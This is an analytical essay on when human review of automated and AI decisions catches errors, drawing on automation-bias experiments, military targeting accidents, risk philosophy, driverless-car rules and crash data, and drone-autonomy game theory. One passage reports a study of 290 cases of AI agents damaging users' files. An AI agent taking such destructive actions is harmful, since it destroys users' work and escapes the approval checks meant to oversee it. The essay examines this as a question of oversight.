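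The policies can also shift blame to the person with the least power over the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The city's police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators were careless, but the chief had chosen to keep using a system that would give them many false matches to catch.

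The argument about false security is the stronger part of Green's critique. If an agency wouldn't use an algorithm without a reviewer, it should have evidence that the reviewer catches the errors it is worried about. The broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms is less well supported. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that much of the empirical research uses artificial checking tasks. Green also cites an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A judge who detains more people than the software recommends may not be making a mistake, since that depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

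Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and give evidence that its planned form of human review works. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Officials could turn the written justification into a formality too, but outsiders could at least read it and challenge the evidence.

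### Conditions under which review works

Human review has worked in some experiments. In a randomised trial, general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, to help assess complex heart cases. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or statements the model had made up. The cardiologists usually spotted them, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists themselves reported the hallucinations, so the 6.5 per cent may not include any they missed.

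Cardiologists using a machine's advice to assess a heart condition have advantages that many overseers lack. They know the subject, can consult the patient's records, and can reject the advice. More generally, to catch errors, reviewers need time, independent information, the authority to refuse, and feedback on their mistakes.

Someone with two seconds to review an output can do little more than check that it looks normal. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people followed AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and put people under time pressure, so the study can't isolate the effect of time.

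The number of decisions a person must review matters, as well as the time allowed for each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval requests prevent damage.

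A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion can judge whether it is plausible, but many AI errors are plausible, so the reviewer also needs independent information. In 31 of the 290 file-damage reports, the approval request showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors, so people need to supervise the work as it happens.

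Extra information can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light rating based on the judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the rating also came from AI models, it would be less useful for mistakes that all the models tend to make.

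A simpler measure is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Green considers this promising, and Horowitz and Kahn used it in their experiment. Their participants may therefore have resisted bad advice better than operators who see the machine's answer first.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling an AI system should not harm the careers of employees measured by how many cases they process. An employee who is formally allowed to reverse a loan refusal, but misses a daily target by doing so, has a good reason not to look for errors. Managers can check whether overruling the system harms careers by comparing how they treat employees who do it often with how they treat those who never do.

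**Feedback.** Reviewers can't learn when to trust the system over their own judgment if they never find out which was right. An employee who approves a wrongful loan refusal will probably never hear that the applicant would have repaid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Managers could also slip such cases into the ordinary workload and tell reviewers which ones they missed. Airports already do this with security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. An agency that did the same could measure what share of these errors its reviewers catch, which is the evidence Green wants before an agency relies on review.

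### Air-defence accidents and the Lavender reports

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, including faults in the system that should have identified friendly aircraft and an established practice of accepting the automated settings. The crews could have held fire, but they would have had to decide largely on information from the same system that had made the mistake. They also had very little time, because a real missile would have been about to hit them.

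Rejecting a machine's correct output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A rule requiring the crew to follow the system might have saved the airliner, but such a rule would not have saved the Tornado.

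Accidents like these show how human review can fail. To estimate how often it fails, researchers would also need to know how many times crews correctly stopped an automated engagement, and armed forces rarely publish that number.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (Drone Wars UK, 2021), Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined well-known failures, including Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. They concluded that decades of adding automated functions had gradually reduced meaningful human control in particular uses of force. The change could affect many armed forces, since the report cites an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems. The study is qualitative and doesn't measure how many errors operators miss.

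People choosing targets with Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, have far more time than a missile crew. The reported figure of about 20 seconds per target comes from one of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whose accounts the Israeli magazine +972 published in April 2024. The magazine also reported that the main check was whether the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

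The Israeli army denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

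If the officers' account is accurate, the review could hardly have worked. Out of 1,000 names, about 100 would have been wrong, and checking the target's sex would have removed only the women among them. A man who had been given a militant's old phone would have passed. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the operators may have reviewed the names carefully while applying a standard that let many errors through, and more time per name would not have helped much. The army has not released records of how long officers spent on each name, how many they rejected, or what investigators later learned about the people killed. Those records could largely settle the matter.

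### Review for accountability or dignity

Even when experiments and records like these show that a particular form of review fails to catch errors, people may still want it for accountability or dignity. A court may want a named official to answer for a decision even if the official rarely improves it, and someone can believe that only a human should decide to kill without believing that humans make fewer mistakes than machines.

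Many people seem to want human involvement for more than error correction. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether a rejected applicant could appeal to a human. Having a human decide raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent had nearly the same effect.

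Applicants didn't value human involvement more when the system made more mistakes, which suggests they wanted it for reasons beyond correcting errors. It was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it rejected 30 per cent. The value of a right to appeal also stayed about the same. The choices were hypothetical, and applicants may have doubted that an appeal to a bad employer would work. Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether people were thinking of dignity, respect or distrust of machines. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that an accurate enough machine would satisfy everyone.

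Evidence about how well overseers perform still matters to people with these other aims. Holding an operator accountable for an error the screen didn't show is unfair and protects whoever bought the system. A rejected applicant who wants a person to consider the application gains nothing if an employee confirms the rejection without opening the file.

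## How much error is acceptable, and for whom

Even if researchers knew exactly how many errors human overseers catch and how many they add, a government would still have to decide whether the oversight was worthwhile. That depends on how bad each kind of error is and who it harms.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the general problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner set out the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asked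 how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

The same reasoning applies to letting a machine act alone. One error in a thousand test cases might be acceptable to everyone if the software sorts holiday photographs, but to no one if it fires a gun.

In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the objection that scientists only need to report probabilities and can leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about that probability, which could also be wrong. Philosophers still argue about whether this reply works. The dispute hardly matters for oversight policy, because even a ministry with a perfect estimate must still decide whether to grant permission.

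Value judgements can also affect the estimate itself. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a 1970s study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists evaluated the rats' liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got different tumour counts each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 evaluation, at the paper industry's request, disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which endangers public health, while one who calls them all cancerous will tend to impose needless costs on industry.

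Weapons tests would raise the same difficulty. An evaluator studying drone footage may have to decide whether a blurred figure beside a tank was a civilian. If evaluators count every doubtful figure as a soldier, governments will see a lower error rate for the weapon. Two governments that accept the same data may therefore also be accepting the evaluators' value judgements.

Douglas adds that a given test can reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other. Reducing both takes a better test, which can be expensive. A two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million at the time.

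### A worked example

Suppose an army base uses software to decide whether to shoot at approaching drones and light aircraft. A wrongful action is a shot at something harmless, and a miss is an attacker that gets through. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 approaches. The variable *w* is the number of misses that would be as bad as one wrongful action.

| | Wrongful actions | Misses | Total harm if *w* = 1 | Total harm if *w* = 2 | Total harm if *w* = 5 |
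|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 200 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,100 |
| With human review | 100 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 800 |

The total harm is the number of wrongful actions multiplied by *w*, plus the number of misses. Review prevents 100 wrongful actions but causes 200 extra misses, perhaps because reviewers hesitate. That is two extra misses for each wrongful action prevented, so review is better only if *w* is more than 2. A state with *w* = 5 will require review, and a state with *w* = 1 will not. They could share their test results, agree on every number in the first two columns and still adopt opposite rules.

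Better evidence can nevertheless narrow the disagreement. If a new study found that trained reviewers caused only 20 extra misses, the threshold would fall from 2 to 0.2, and both states would require review without changing their values. If the study found 1,000 extra misses, the threshold would rise to 10, and neither would require it. A state's choice depends on which side of the threshold its values fall, so a study can settle the argument if it moves the threshold outside the range of values that people actually hold.

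### When the errors fall on different people

Using a single *w* assumes that one group suffers all the harm. At the base, wrongful shots harm pilots and villagers, while misses harm soldiers. Review halves the wrongful shots but triples the misses, so a villager who gets no protection from the base should prefer review, and a soldier who thinks only of the danger to the base should prefer the machine alone. They can disagree even if both are right about the facts and their own interests.

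The state must then decide how much each group's safety counts. Suppose it considers a wrongful shot five times as bad as a miss when its own citizens bear both. If the villagers are foreigners and it gives their safety only 30 per cent of the weight it gives its citizens' safety, *w* falls to 1.5, and the state stops requiring review. Few governments would publish such a discount, but any rule that exposes foreign civilians to more danger to protect the state's own soldiers may imply one.

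Totals can also hide what happens to a minority. Suppose a tenth of the cases involve members of one ethnic group and the machine spreads its wrongful actions evenly, so that 20 of the 200 affect that group. If the reviewers are prejudiced, 60 of their 100 wrongful actions might affect it. Review would then halve the total but triple the number that the minority suffers. This worry is realistic, because American judges have treated Black and white defendants with the same risk score differently.

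Many people also consider an error worse if the victim never agreed to the risk or the harm can't be repaired, so a government may tolerate more wrongly frozen bank accounts than wrongful shootings.

### Three ways to set an acceptable risk

Regulators faced similar choices about nuclear power and chemicals long before AI. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US nuclear regulator, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that no single number can express acceptable risk for a whole society. People choose between options, so a risk worth taking when the alternative is worse may be unacceptable when a safer option appears.

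They examined three ways a government can decide what is acceptable: relying on experts' professional judgement, using the risks society has tolerated before as a guide, or calculating the best choice with a formal model. They argued that each method tends to favour particular interests, so choosing one is a political decision. They also thought that separating facts from values greatly clarifies a debate, but that a clean separation is often impossible because people's values influence which facts they look for.

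Rules for driverless cars draw on all three methods. Engineers and auditors judge whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough, researchers compare crash rates, and the usual benchmark is a human driver. That benchmark reflects what people have tolerated in the past, which is a doubtful guide. Human driving kills more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, and people put up with it partly because they had no alternative. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road-safety officials complained that the public quietly accepts this record while expecting driverless cars to be flawless.

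### Four sets of rules for driverless cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of how far evidence can settle the matter. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and researchers can count them, yet governments differ in the role they give people.

| Place | Who gives permission | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A federal authority approves the vehicle, and a regional one approves the area | A technical supervisor must be able to approve manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off |
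| Britain | The government authorises the vehicle | A licensed operator is responsible for overseeing journeys on which nobody aboard is in charge |
| United States | Individual states, on very different terms | Varies by state |
| China | National ministries approve car models, and cities approve areas | A driverless taxi service may use remote safety operators, at least one for every three cars |

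Germany's 2021 law puts the technical supervisor in the loop for unusual manoeuvres but doesn't require them to watch the car constantly. If a car can't continue by itself, for instance because a lorry blocks the lane, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve. The law also covers who bears an error. If a crash is unavoidable and endangers several people, the software may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics, such as age or sex, a rule that rests on a moral judgment and can't be derived from crash data.

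Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers crashed half as often as average ones. A car that crashed 40 per cent less often than the average driver would save many lives but still fail the British test. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

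The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). California requires separate permits for testing, deployment and carrying paying passengers. Texas long required no permit, but a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before running commercial driverless services.

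China expands access through pilot schemes. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two level 3 car models, but only for specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Its 2023 guidelines specify how much supervision is enough, requiring at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis. The ratio doesn't measure how well operators supervise, so a company could comply with operators who rarely notice anything but would break the rule if it had one excellent operator for ten cars.

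### What the crash data show

Most of the evidence on crash rates comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, found significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The drop was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo puts it at 96 per cent, with a plausible range of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

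The researchers work for Waymo, so an outside check is useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared crashes serious enough to report to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 68 per cent.

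The reduction varied a lot by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 76 per cent for Phoenix and 35 per cent for San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. But the Austin figure covered only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly. An official in Austin at the time could reasonably have waited for more evidence or gone ahead, depending on which mistake seemed worse.

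More driving has since removed much of that doubt. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, including 21 million in Austin, where Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Across all its cities, it reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. But those miles exposed other road users to the cars before anyone knew the result, so gathering the evidence required deciding whose risk was acceptable.

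The gains also seem to reach people who never chose to ride in a driverless car. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance (seven instead of about 93), and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists. The reduction is smaller, at 48 per cent, for injury crashes in which one car hits another from behind.

Deaths are harder to compare precisely, because only about three would be expected with human drivers over this distance, at the US average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

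#### How counting rules affect the results

Researchers must also decide what to count. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the kinds of crashes that driverless and ordinary cars have, using reports from every US operator. At first, driverless cars seemed to have ten times the usual share of serious crashes while reversing. But Jang had counted a crash as serious if either vehicle was towed, and operators often tow a driverless car that is barely damaged because it can't resume driving by itself. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of the reversing crashes qualified as serious.

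An empty car also has no passengers to injure. Roughly half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty, and Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash hurt someone. Crashes involving occupied driverless cars still injured people less often than ordinary crashes.

The wording of the reports matters too. Jang used an AI model to classify crashes from descriptions that the operators had written. Damage records indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to how the operators told the story and relied on the damage records instead. Like Douglas's pathologists, whoever classifies the crashes can make the same events look more or less dangerous.

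These problems don't overturn the main finding, since Waymo's advantage is large and appears in several measures. A bigger problem is that the crash-rate studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, while governments disagree about how much supervision driverless cars need. A fair test of Germany's supervisor or China's ratio would run the same cars with different amounts of supervision. Waymo's cars also have remote staff who can advise them when they get stuck, so its record doesn't show how they would do without human help.

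### Good averages and particular failures

Regulators have acted against Waymo despite its low crash rate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. Some had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo had updated its software to prevent this a year earlier, but most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's earlier recall filing reported no collisions.

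Human drivers in the United States also pass stopped school buses illegally, tens of millions of times a year by one estimate based on bus drivers' counts. But NHTSA has reasons to consider more than whether Waymo's cars do it more often per mile. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, and an update can remove it from all of them, so demanding a repair makes sense even if the cars are already safer than people. The people at risk are also children, and many voters would do more to protect them than to protect adults.

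California's motor vehicle department went further in November and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", although nobody had reported a collision or injury from cars entering the closed zones. The IIHS study left out freeways because Waymo did not use them at the time, so these incidents don't contradict it. The officials faced Rudner's problem in practice when they had to decide whether a few near-disasters were enough evidence to stop a service with a good record elsewhere.

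### Whether the rules are converging

Governments now use similar language about driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving, with support from China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The central principle of the draft rules was that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Britain's Act uses nearly the same words.

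The rules come in two versions because the countries belong to different agreements. The EU and Japan are among those that use UN regulations, which bind a country once it applies them. The United States and China use a non-binding template, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that a country can decline to adopt the template if it explains why in writing. The binding version, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, and more than a fifth of them must object to block the regulation.

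Neither version sets a maximum crash rate. Both rely mainly on monitoring after the cars go on sale and on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer submits for review. In UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official explains that the drafts depend less on strict tests with pass marks. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves each authority to decide how much evidence is enough.

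The benchmark driver is also open to interpretation. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal for explanatory text, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, taking account of national differences. They could use a reference driver or a description of good behaviour. An earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping uses a reference driver who, when another car cuts in, takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Engineers calculate whether this driver would have avoided the crash, and the automated system must do at least as well. A slower reference driver would make the same car easier to approve. Researchers can measure how quickly real drivers react, but someone must choose which of them count as competent and careful.

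Governments have so far converged much more on what manufacturers must demonstrate than on what people must do while the cars drive. Accumulating data probably helped them agree on the requirements for manufacturers by showing that a demanding standard was achievable. Trade gave them another reason to agree, because countries that apply the binding regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell one design in many markets. According to UNECE, one delegate nevertheless told the UN forum that her country's own regulation would build on the template with additional and more detailed provisions.

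### How aviation settled a similar question

Aviation shows that evidence can sometimes settle whether people should defer to a machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on a collision course above Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people aboard died, many of them children.

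The rules at the time were unclear about which instruction had priority. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller as the main protection and the system as an additional aid. After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, made clear that pilots must follow the system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

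The worked example helps explain why governments that disagreed about much else accepted the rule. Here a wrongful action is an unnecessary climb or descent, which wastes some fuel and perhaps causes a few bruises, while a miss can kill everyone on two aircraft. Hardly anyone would give the wrongful action more than a tiny fraction of the weight of the miss. Countries did not need to agree on an exact value of *w*, since every plausible value led to the same rule.

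Both crews, the controller and both governments also wanted the aircraft to stay apart, and they shared a measure of success, because flight recorders show how close the aircraft came. The controller had an older picture of the aircraft's positions and did not know what the systems had told the pilots, but the machine did not threaten any interest he was defending.

Each crew is also safest when both obey their systems, because the two systems exchange signals and choose opposite directions. Mixing rules is especially dangerous. If one airline's pilots follow the machine and another's follow the controller, both aircraft can move the same way, as at Überlingen. A common rule would have been valuable even if the machine had been only slightly better than the controller.

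The agreement still came late. In January 2001 two Japanese airliners had narrowly avoided a collision after one crew followed a controller against the system's advice, and Japan had asked ICAO to look into it. The rule also covers only a few seconds of a flight. Controllers still direct traffic, and pilots generally carry out the system's instructions by hand. The rule is good evidence that people can agree to defer to a machine on a narrow task, but it is little evidence of whether they would hand over the whole job.

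Some disputes about AI have similar features. Allied armies all want to avoid shooting down each other's aircraft, they can count such accidents, and each benefits when the others' air defences identify aircraft correctly. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, Britain and the United States had strong reasons to want the same answer about when crews should override the software. Disputes over rules on braking for pedestrians are fairly similar, since most people are pedestrians at some times and drivers or passengers at others.

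Loan decisions fit the aviation rule less well. A bank loses money on a bad loan, while a wrongly refused applicant loses a car or a home, and the two rarely exchange places. Enemies in a war have opposite aims, so they disagree about whether a missile that gets through is a failure. They may still share an interest in preventing accidental attacks that neither government ordered. An agreement limited to such accidents would resemble the aviation rule much more than a general treaty on autonomous weapons would.

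### If the machine made fewer errors of every kind

Engineers might hope to end the dispute by building a machine that is better in every respect. Suppose an upgrade to the base's software cuts its errors to 80 wrongful actions and 90 misses. The old machine with human review made 100 wrongful actions and 300 misses, so the new machine alone does better on both counts, and the value of *w* no longer affects that comparison.

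But the army could also have people review the new machine. If review cut its wrongful actions to 60 and raised its misses to 200, it would add 5.5 misses for each wrongful action it prevented. The state with *w* = 5 would now drop its requirement, while one with *w* = 6 would keep it, so better engineering would persuade only some governments. The argument about errors would end only if review no longer prevented either kind for any group the machine affects. That may happen on some tasks, since people already tend to reduce the accuracy of machines that outperform them.

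Some people would still object, either on grounds of dignity or because accuracy doesn't confer authority. A retired detective might judge guilt more reliably than most juries, but nobody would let her convict people on her own, and a defendant could accept that she is usually right and still demand a trial.

This reply is persuasive for criminal punishment and for killing, where the decision itself expresses how a society treats a person. It carries little weight for collision avoidance, because nobody claims a right to have a human choose whether an aircraft climbs. Even where the reply applies, requiring a human decision has drawbacks. At the upgraded base, a state that requires review for reasons of authority prevents 20 wrongful shots but lets 110 more attackers through, and its soldiers are entitled to ask whether the principle justifies the added danger.

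## Military rivalry and the difficulty of verifying human control

An army can want people to approve attacks and still drop that requirement in wartime. If the enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator, or fires without waiting for human approval, an army that insists on approval may lose ground and soldiers. Two rivals might therefore both prefer to require approval, yet both stop because neither trusts the other to keep requiring it.

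### How jamming and speed favour autonomy

Suppose an operator steers a small drone by video towards a tank ten kilometres away. In the last kilometre, a jammer near the tank drowns out the signal, and the drone crashes. The two armies in Ukraine have both responded to this problem by sending more drones, replacing the radio with a cable, and installing software that finishes the attack without the operator.

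By 2025 Russia and Ukraine were both flying large numbers of drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them. Jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the operator keeps control until impact. But the spool adds weight, and the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Jamming therefore makes human control harder but doesn't make autonomy unavoidable.

The usual software is terminal guidance, which keeps the drone heading for a target the operator has marked, even after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Washington research institute CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that this autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent, an army needs almost seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than one and a half. The estimate is rough, but even if the true improvement were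 half as large, the army would need just over two drones for each hit.

With terminal guidance, a person has still chosen the target, so the US directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous. If jamming starts before the operator has found a target, there is more pressure to let the drone find one itself. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. That month, Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. Its security service said that drones that lost their signal used AI to help them continue along planned routes. People had chosen the bombers as targets long before the attack.

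In most well-documented cases, a person still picks the target that the weapon attacks. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, March 2026) reported mounting concern about "semi-autonomous" weapons that armies had used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. But software that can follow a tank through smoke already has much of the capability it would need to find one.

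The speed of attacks also puts pressure on states to loosen human control. If forty drones reach a base within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only twelve, and an enemy who knows this will send more. One side's large swarms therefore make it more dangerous for the other side to require human approval, even if the attacker's own operators approve every target.

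Automation on both sides has dangers of its own. In a 2017 article on strategic stability, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer compared opposing autonomous weapons to the trading programs that have caused sudden stock-market crashes by reacting to one another. Two fleets of armed drones could similarly turn a false alarm into a battle before any officer understood what was happening. Both governments have reason to fear this, so each might prefer mutual restraint.

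### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces around large numbers of cheap drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the military's twelfth combatant command and would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

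Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November requires officials to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes none. The approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost to build.

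Neither phrase removes human approval, and a remotely piloted drone is also unmanned. But a force of cheap drones saves less money if each needs a trained pilot, so the command will have a continuing reason to let one person supervise many drones. The quoted mission doesn't mention human control, which is still left to the directive and its eventual replacement.

Hegseth named the project after the battle of Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France later won the war. A rival can copy or counter a new weapon, so the advantage of automating first may not last.

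### A game between two states

A simple game shows when restraint makes sense. Each of two states either restrains itself, by requiring a person to approve every attack, or automates, by letting weapons attack without approval. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same ones. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
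| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State automates** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, and the worst for either is to wait for approval while its rival doesn't. Automating against a restrained rival brings a military advantage, but in this version the risk of accidents and escalation outweighs it, so the payoff is 3 instead of 4.

Let *p* be the probability the state assigns to its rival restraining itself. Restraint then has an expected value of 4*p*, and automating has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to restrain itself expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from automating. It will automate, and so will a rival with the same doubts, leaving each with 2 although both wanted the outcome worth 4.

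Even imperfect verification can help. Suppose the state initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or cheating, and that inspections always clear an honest rival but miss 40 per cent of cheats. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 honest ones and 20 cheats would pass. A rival that passes therefore has a 50 in 70 chance of being honest, or about 71 per cent, which is enough for restraint. If inspections missed 60 per cent of cheats, the chance would be 50 in 80, or 62.5 per cent, which is too low. Under these assumptions, inspectors need to catch just over half of all cheats.

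If automating against a restrained rival is instead worth 5, perhaps because it would win a war quickly, then automating is worth 2 + 3*p* on average. That is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every possible value of *p*. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by automating, because 5 is more than 4. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one a stag hunt.

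Better verification doesn't by itself help in the prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by cheating even when it is sure its rival won't, but it can help if the rival will respond to cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the rival to automate too, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2. Cheating then yields 5 − 3*d* on average, while mutual restraint yields 4, so restraint is better if *d* is more than one-third. Restraint can also be better over several years, even if cheating succeeds at first. A state that gains 5 in the first year and 2 in each of the next two, after its rival has caught up, ends up with 9, while three years of mutual restraint would have given it 12. A government that expects the war to be over before its rival can respond has neither of these reasons for restraint.

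How governments see their incentives therefore matters. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice between responsible limits and keeping up with adversaries as a prisoner's dilemma. Many treaty supporters treat it as closer to a stag hunt, in which states would cooperate if they trusted each other to do the same. Each view may be right for different weapons. A state gains little from being the only one with unpredictable weapons, but a lot from terminal guidance that cuts the number of drones needed to hit a target from seven to two.

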